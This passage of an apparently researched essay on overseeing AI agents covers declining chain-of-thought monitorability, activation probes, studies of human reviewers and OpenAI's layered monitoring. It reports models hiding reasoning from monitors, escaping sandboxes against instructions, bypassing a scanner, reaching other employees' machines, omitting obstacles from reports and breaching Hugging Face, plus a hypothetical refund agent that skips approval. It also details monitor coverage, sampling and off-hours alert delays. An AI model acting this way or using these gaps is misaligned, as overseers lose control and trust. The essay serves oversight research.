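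This account doesn't contradict what OpenAI said about Astra, but it makes architecture a plausible cause of future losses. It also fits poorly with the March finding that more reinforcement learning is associated with less control. The effect may depend on the model or on the kind of reinforcement learning, in which case neither result would hold generally.

The stand-ins also have a limited connection to actual evasion. Inc. Russia reported that in some of OpenAI's separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Astra's controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, but this doesn't mean that it evades monitors nearly four times as often.

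People disagree about how worrying the loss is. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That comparison is hard to interpret on its own, because a monitor that reads reasoning may raise fewer flags when there is less to read.

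Six days after the launch, OpenAI corrected the system card to make clearer that its measure of "metagaming" (when a model considers how someone will grade or monitor it) counts only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A lower count could mean that the model considers its graders less, or that it writes about them less.

When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, the model could adjust its reasoning to make detection less likely, even without being instructed to evade it. Astra gave monitors less evidence of hacking when OpenAI asked it to be hard to monitor, but didn't seem able to give them more when asked to be easy to monitor.

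Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring of reasoning had no good substitute. After OpenAI found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitoring the chain of thought has lost most of its value where it matters, or soon will. But he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

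A reviewer should therefore probably treat reasoning that shows no problem, from a model like Astra, as weak evidence that a short, simple violation didn't happen. Reasoning that does reveal a problem is as useful as before, and the reviewer can still check the actions. Better evidence on the harder cases may come from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months. Among other things, the team will assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards.

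### How other sources of evidence may erode

A reviewer who loses part of the reasoning will have to rely more on other evidence, which may also erode. In a report that AISI published in May 2026, Taylor and Heitmann's team examined five sources of evidence, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities.

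| Source of evidence | What reviewers rely on now | How it may erode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Harmful actions look harmful, and models behave in tests as they do in use | Models recognise tests and adjust, or cause harm through actions that look innocent |
| Chain of thought | Models work through complex problems in readable text | Models need less text, or new designs move the reasoning into internal states |
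| Internal states | People can interpret some of the model's internal representations | Models may develop concepts that people don't share |
| Memory | Agents store notes and communicate in text | Agents may store memories as lists of numbers, or keep learning between sessions |
| Honesty training | Developers can train models to admit what they did | The honesty may not carry over from training to real use |

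Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and find that newer methods are not mature enough to make up for the losses. They consider the chain of thought the most informative source at present. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. The refund agent's edit wasn't obviously incriminating, since correcting an order record is normal.

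These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely in internal states would become dominant. They also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing them, would be enough to prevent harm. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some of these properties could be lost without anyone noticing.

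In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This supports the direction of the May forecast, though it doesn't show that every predicted loss will occur.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), also published on 2 December, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. Under this definition, the refund agent could remain monitorable with an empty chain of thought if the order database showed the edit. But according to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so a shop can't assume that one source of evidence will make up for what another misses.

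### Keeping the reasoning readable

One way developers can slow the decline is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model at a higher reasoning effort could match a larger one at a low effort and be easier to monitor, although it cost more to run. A shop that handles millions of refunds could limit the added cost by reserving the slower model for cases that involve edits or large payments.

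Penalising a model during training for what its reasoning reveals can teach it to hide the evidence instead of changing its behaviour. The usual advice is therefore to keep a monitor's verdict on the reasoning out of the score that trains the agent. When a reviewer finds a bad edit, the shop can still tighten the agent's permissions or rewrite the policy.

This advice could rule out process supervision, in which developers reward good intermediate steps as well as good results. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that process supervision may make models safer but may require training the chain of thought directly. The brief allows that future research could favour the method even if monitorability suffers. A developer who made that choice would have to give less weight to clean reasoning afterwards, and would need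 another way to check what the model was doing.

Keeping review and reward separate is also not enough. If OpenAI is right that Astra's sparser reasoning was unintentional, monitorability can fall without anyone training a model to write less. Korbak and colleagues had already urged developers in 2025 to consider how their development decisions affect a model's monitorability.

More recent proposals would make those effects visible to outsiders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants independently verified reports on the "opaque serial depth" of both released models and internal prototypes. This is roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can compute before it has to write something readable. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough for outside evaluators to verify the reports without seeing a model's design.

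Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Perplexity is a sensible choice because OpenAI found that models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. But it measures opacity only indirectly, and two models with the same perplexity could differ in how much of their reasoning is visible.

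### Activation probes as a second source

An activation probe reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. While the refund agent processes the order, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A developer collects runs with and without some property, such as deception, and records *h* for each. The developer then fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. For a new run, a common kind of probe gives

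probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds very little computation and can run on every step, including steps where the agent wrote no reasoning.

A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles the states in the examples with the property. If a probe for deception scores high just as the agent writes about keeping an accurate record, a reviewer has good reason to check the customer's message. But the score doesn't prove that deception caused the edit. A probe for evading approval might score high simply because the policy the agent is reading mentions approval.

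Researchers can test whether an internal state caused an action by changing the state and seeing whether the action changes, just as they change an input in a faithfulness experiment. If they remove the pattern that the probe detects and the agent still edits the label, the pattern probably didn't cause the edit.

Probes are hard to validate because someone has to know which training examples really have the property. Labels taken from the written reasoning would miss whatever that reasoning leaves out, and so would a probe trained on them. Developers can instead instruct a model to deceive, but a probe trained on those examples may not detect deception that arises without an instruction. Good results on held-out examples of the same kind wouldn't reveal either problem.

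Naagarajan and Streif detected failed runs from internal states. Their result doesn't show that a probe for motives would work, because it is much harder to verify why an agent acted than whether its run failed.

Taylor and colleagues report that developers are beginning to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced methods of examining a model's internal states remain experimental. They call these methods a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to replace what other sources may lose. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses probes as a first screen that tolerates false alarms, a much less demanding use than making a final judgement.

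Some violations may involve no deception for a probe to detect. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of *Loss of Oversight*, notes that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. The refund agent may have considered the dented box a good reason to change the label. A deception probe would then correctly give a low score, but the refund would still lack the required approval.

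Probes also require access to the model's internal states. A shop that rents its model would have to rely on the provider to run the probe and to disclose how often it misses cases or raises false alarms.

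## Studies of people who review agents

When a monitor or a probe flags the refund run, a person eventually has to read the agent's reasoning and tool calls and notice that the agent itself created the condition that let it skip the approval. Researchers have begun to test how well people review records like these. Most of the experiments are small, and most test whether people can spot a wrong answer, not whether they can spot that an agent broke a rule while getting a good result.

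### Tracing which sentences mattered

A reviewer who accepts the dented-box explanation assumes that the thought about the box led to the edit. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify such links. They used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. To check whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

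Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither taking longer nor having a technical background helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right in only 40% of these (the abstract gives 42%).

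In one example question, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem, but the model didn't need that repetition because it could still read the 60 metres in the problem itself.

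The shop's reviewer only has to decide whether the box or the approval rule led to the edit, which is an easier question. Levy and colleagues' result shows that a sentence can fit the story well without having had any influence, but it doesn't show that people would do as badly on the reviewer's question. How misleading the text is also seems to depend on the model, since participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's.

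### Whether reasoning helps people catch errors

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group something different with the answer:

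| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw none, but no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and the two-sided one lowered it by about seven points. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance. The table does show that full reasoning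 didn't protect people from wrong answers, since those who saw it still accepted more than half of them.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the actual reasoning helpful in only 56.5%, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument after the answer was produced.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI-generated answers missed more errors when the supporting information came from a language model and recommended a decision. They did not report trusting this support more than other kinds. A monitor that writes "no violation found" above a transcript could also lead the shop's reviewer to miss more errors.

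*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to agent review, three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran the agent themselves, and one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

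In the second study, participants judged finished runs. When they accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process. A reviewer could accept the refund run for the same reason.

### How developers review agents at work

Experiments put a run in front of someone and ask for a verdict. At work, people first decide whether to look at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, and grouped the answers into four forms of oversight:

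| Form | What developers did |
| --- | --- |
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the work into small tasks, sometimes wrote the hardest part themselves |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs or reasoning, and stopped the agent if it went off course |
| Post-hoc review | Compared code before and after, ran tests, asked another model to judge |

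Developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never set out to read the reasoning. They looked more closely when a run took unusually long, when the conversation had run to many turns, or when a test failed. They were also more careful with code that had to fit into an existing system. One participant approved each line of such code, because colleagues would rely on that participant to know what it did. For prototypes, some let the agent run with hardly any checks. The refund run would not have prompted closer review for any of these reasons, since it was short and routine and ended in the expected state.

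When developers did review, they used shortcuts. They read the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, which is the "faithful proxy" that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite. They took passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed file lists, change summaries and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd. When the subject was new to them, they trusted the agent. One developer who had never used a particular library said there was no choice but to believe the model.

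Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for people who have to ship software. But interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and the participants' tasks were small. People who supervise agents for hours may work differently.

### Approval rates and attention over time

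Larger datasets record what reviewers did, though usually not whether they were right. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

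The researchers think habituation best explains this, meaning that reviewers stopped looking as hard. Their evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Both findings also fit a more favourable explanation, in which reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and agents may have improved. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out improvement. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the code spent waiting, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

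Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

A better measure is how many dangerous requests people stop. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic compared human testers with an automated classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 143 (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If these figures are right, they are the most direct evidence here that attention declines within a single session. But they are second-hand, and Anthropic was using the comparison to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. Choosing between the two also requires knowing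 how many harmless commands each would block.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. So the same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny seem more willing to object when they see a whole plan. This is encouraging for post-hoc review, which covers whole runs, although people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a fault.

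### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight is a predictable result of how companies build and deploy agents. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise their skills, and the less prepared they are to take over when they have to. Applied to agents, the argument is that reviewers have too much to review, lack context, are prone to automation bias and lose their skills. The evidence for these premises varies a lot.

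The volume of material that reviewers face is easy to document. Magentic-UI's users found its records long and repetitive, and the developers skimmed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. The paper attributes the use of automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise face. This explanation is plausible, but reports of failures can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

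Lack of context is mainly a problem for people who approve actions live. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 file reports. Someone who reviews a run afterwards with a complete case file has much less of this problem.

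As evidence of automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed a system's wrong suggestions and were more likely to agree with a decision if they saw it before making their own. The experiments in which people read an AI's reasoning are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the bias, because a participant who can't solve an exam problem and accepts half of the wrong answers may be guessing.

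Loss of skill is the premise that matters most in the long run, and it has the least direct support. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence includes people's accounts of their own decline and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Showing that reviewing agents makes people worse reviewers would require testing the same people's ability to find errors before and after months of the work. The drop within a session that Hyrax reports is a different effect, because a break may help a tired reviewer recover but will not restore lost skill.

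Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk rather than an observed effect.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but the developers did adapt to some extent by learning to plan with the agent and give it smaller tasks. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the developer interviews don't count as independent support, because the paper relies on the interviews for some of its evidence and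 Samir Passi is an author of both studies.

### What might help reviewers

Designers can replace the full transcript with a view of the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three such views in their second study. Participants noticed 39% of the agent's wrong results with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between views, so the comparison is rough.

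They then built the checklist into a new interface and tested it on 12 new people. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary interface, too small a difference to be meaningful with so few participants. With the new interface, people who correctly rejected a wrong result took about 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who wrongly accepted one were more confident (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suspect the green check marks caused this extra confidence. The interface showed a check mark whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it was not, which made the agent's errors more convincing.

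A better view of a run can help people find things. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for long agent runs, eight participants answered 93% of factual questions about a run correctly, compared with 80% when they used a dashboard. The questions covered things like how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. A reviewer with this tool might find the label edit sooner, but she would still have to recognise it as a problem. People using the evidence graph that Sun and colleagues built for automated monitors might also find such an edit without recognising it as a problem.

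The developers also said that smaller tasks make review easier, because each change touches less code and they can test it separately. But if the shop split correcting order records and issuing refunds into separate tasks, someone would still have to review them together to catch a case like the refund.

A second reader, like a second monitor, adds little if both believe the same story about a dented box. Levy and colleagues' participants often agreed on the wrong answer, so agreement between readers is weak evidence that they are right. Some disagreements come from differences in values rather than attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). A shop with two readers therefore needs a rule for settling disputes.

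The second reader could be another agent. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a team of agents, in which the human overseer detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents it calls "cogs". Agents caught many errors themselves, so the human wouldn't necessarily have missed the rest, but the figures suggest that much of the checking in such a team happens without the person.

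Reading the agent's actions before its explanation is an easy change to make. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common agent error in its preliminary study was a mismatch between what the agent said it did and what it did. One of the Magentic-UI users read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained two. If the shop's reviewer saw only the tool calls at first, she would see a label edit followed by a refund, with no approval request. She could write down her judgment of those actions before reading about the dented box. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to a judgment in advance in this way to reduce anchoring.

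Holding back the reasoning may not be enough by itself to keep reviewers from accepting wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanation accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw the full reasoning. But they couldn't check the answer, whereas the shop's reviewer has the order history. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants felt lost when a view separated the evidence from the process, so the reviewer should probably still see the reasoning, but later.

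Planted test cases measure a reviewer's judgement but don't directly improve it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes sending reviewers faulty proposals that the system blocks before they take effect, and recording how many the reviewers catch, how long they take and how often they reject anything. The shop could mix 50 invented refund runs with improper edits into a reviewer's normal work. If she caught 30, her recall would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss cases a break, a change of task or retraining.

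The invented runs have to resemble real violations, or the result will hardly apply to the refund agent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to evaluate staff. A reviewer who fears for her job has a reason to flag anything doubtful, which would raise both her recall and the number of false alarms. The shop would therefore also have to track how many sound runs she flags.

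## What organisations report about their own monitoring

Some AI developers have published accounts of how they monitor the agents they use for their own research and coding. These accounts are good evidence of how a company designed its monitoring system and which failures it admits to, but much weaker evidence of how many problems the system misses, because the company usually picks the tests and decides which results to publish.

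### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and that it applied this persistence too broadly, treating the sandbox as another obstacle.

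In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark asked for them on GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. OpenAI knew what the model had done and could judge it, but couldn't retract the result.

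In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was solving. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model got around it. It said so openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user, so the written reasoning was very useful here. With a model that writes less, like GPT-6 Astra, reviewers might have had only its actions to examine.

Many safety controls deal with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that this isn't enough for long runs, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, as in the refund run. Over a long enough run, a model can also learn what an approval system doesn't detect.

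OpenAI paused access to the model while it dealt with these problems. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better, because the model had been losing track of them on long runs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether it should continue. The user probably knows the task better than a security team would, but also wants it finished.

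To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples of what they missed:

- The model started a second agent session with fewer restrictions than the task required.
- After a resource disappeared, the model logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried, without success, to reach machines belonging to other employees. It had no good reason to do either.
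- When its commands froze, the model tried to stop every process it had the power to stop.

The third attempt did no damage only because the command timed out. The "low severity" rating therefore seems to reflect what happened more than what the agent tried to do. A reviewer trying to prevent the next incident might rate at least the last two higher.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it reran or how many actions the monitor missed. It also notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so a rerun that raised no alerts may have contained nothing to catch. The test supports the claim that monitoring improved, but it doesn't establish what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches.

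By the July account, OpenAI had restored limited access for several weeks and had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on where the monitors were running. That month, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that this began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where the company had no misalignment monitors running.

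### The stages of OpenAI's review

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after that incident and described the result on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Like the shop's two monitors, the system spends little on each case at first and more on the cases that remain:

| Stage | What it examines | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation probes | The model's internal states | Flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest go to the reviewing model |
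| Reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
| Investigating agent | The agent's available history across the whole task | It reconstructs events, and may run code in isolation to check evidence |
| Automated cross-check, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs, other telemetry and earlier incidents | It decides whether to alert a person |
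| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | They contain the incident or dismiss the alert |

OpenAI's probes tolerate false alarms, but the company also sends a random 5% of traffic to the reviewing model because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI. If a behaviour the probes can't detect occurs in ten separate pieces of traffic, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewing model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 59 occurrences, the chance is 95%. The sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated behaviour, but it would usually miss a single serious act.

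OpenAI sends two kinds of work straight to the reviewing model without screening it with probes first: frontier reinforcement learning, which trains its most advanced models, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. The probes may miss too much to decide what gets reviewed in such important work, or they may flag so much of it that screening would save little reading.

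The reviewing model sees the context the agent had when it acted. It needs this to tell whether an instruction permitted an action. But it also reads the agent's explanation, so the story of the dented box could persuade it too. Newer models may also leave more out of their reports. In his commentary on the GPT-6.2 models, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

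The cross-check with telemetry is the best protection against such omissions, but it would add little in the refund case, where the agent's own tool calls already show the edit.

OpenAI uses two kinds of investigating agent. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Other alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns that reviews of single runs would miss. The system therefore has separate processes for intervening in time to change an outcome and for changing the model later.

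When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged, so that the model has no incentive to hide its reasoning. This follows the usual advice, but the model may still earn a reward for a trick that a monitor caught. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks these flags as training proceeds and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the whole run. If staff kept modifying runs until the flags disappeared, some of the pressure to hide reasoning could return, though probably in a weaker form.

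### Coverage and response times

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most, but not all, of the work done by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

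Monitoring a workload doesn't mean that someone will respond quickly. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from calling people around the clock for every workload. Combined with NDTV Profit's account of the stages, this gives the following picture:

| Workload | First automated check | When an alert can call a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Reviewing model | At any hour |
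| Other monitored internal work, apparently including evaluations | Activation probes | During working hours |
| Internal use of Codex | Reviewing model | Calls switched off |
| Some outside use of the most capable models | An adapted version of the system | Not routinely at OpenAI, though business customers can receive alerts |

Codex traffic thus gets some of the closest automated review, but its alerts don't trigger urgent calls. That may be sensible if most of the alerts are false or minor, but a serious case could wait until someone reads the reports.

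The delay also depends on how often the reviewing model checks the agent's work. For frontier training and Codex, it does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can be long, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. High-priority alerts typically reach people within a further 15 minutes where calls are switched on. Together, these would usually bring an action taken just after a check to a person's attention within about 45 minutes, plus the time the reviewing model needs. Although this is fast for post-hoc review, it is slow relative to how quickly a program can act.

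The quality of the sandbox matters as much as that of the review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents monitoring as one safeguard alongside sandboxes and measures that block actions.

A shop that rented one of OpenAI's most capable models would get the adapted version of the system. It can pause a conversation and show the user why, and a business customer can have alerts sent to its own security team. But the shop's staff would have to judge these cases themselves, since OpenAI's reviewers don't routinely see them. The monitoring covers only some ways of connecting to the model, and the monitor may have less context if the customer's contract forbids OpenAI to retain data. The monitor would also have no basis for flagging the refund unless the agent's instructions included the shop's approval rule.

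### The cost of monitoring

In August, when OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, Constantin (2026) reported the company's estimate that its safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. Even a rough number is useful, because the experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted had called monitoring expensive without giving a figure. But the estimate predates the October description, and the overhead could have changed as OpenAI added coverage. It also excludes the salaries of the people who respond.

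The probes can reduce this cost considerably. If they flag a share *s* of traffic, the share that reaches the reviewing model is

s + 0.05(1 − s).

If the probes flag 10% of the traffic, the reviewing model reads 14.5% of it. If each reading takes a tenth of the computing the agent used, reading everything would add 10% to the agent's computing, while reading 14.5% would add about 1.5%, plus the small amount the probes use. These inputs are invented, but they show why a company would want a first stage that uses little computing, and why skipping that stage for frontier training and Codex takes a lot more.

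The shop can't simply add 20% to its own budget. Its runs are shorter than OpenAI's training runs, so they are cheaper to read, but it would pay market prices for the reviewing model and can't run probes on a model it rents.

### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. The actual breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after the point at which the system raised this alert. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents before they accessed outside services.

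OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also built much of the system after the incident, so its staff knew what kind of attack the monitors had to find. The test shows that the new system would probably catch a repeat of a known attack, but it is much less certain that it would catch a different one. Live agents might also change course when interrupted, which a recording can't do.

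A single successful alert also gives no information about false alarms, which are the reason for limiting calls to working hours. If evaluations fall under that limit, as Diario TI's account suggests, an alert at 7 p.m. on a Friday could wait 62 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is about twice the margin in the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, which would avoid this delay. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This safeguard seems especially valuable because it would still work when no one was clearly responsible for the alert.

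A real case in September provides better evidence of how quickly monitors and reviewers can respond. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, after strengthening its containment.

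In this case people learned what had happened, judged it and changed the system within days. But it happened in frontier training, the only workload whose alerts can wake someone at any hour. OpenAI also knows about this case because the monitors caught it. If another model had escaped unnoticed in the same month, the account would not include it, so a list of successful detections can't be used to calculate recall, the share of all incidents that the monitors catch.

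OpenAI has more systematic tests, which use recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference, and it doesn't publish the detection rates. Sol is the predecessor of Astra, one of the models the system monitors. If each new monitor needs its own tuning, an older model will probably monitor a company's newest agents for some time.

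### Checks by outsiders

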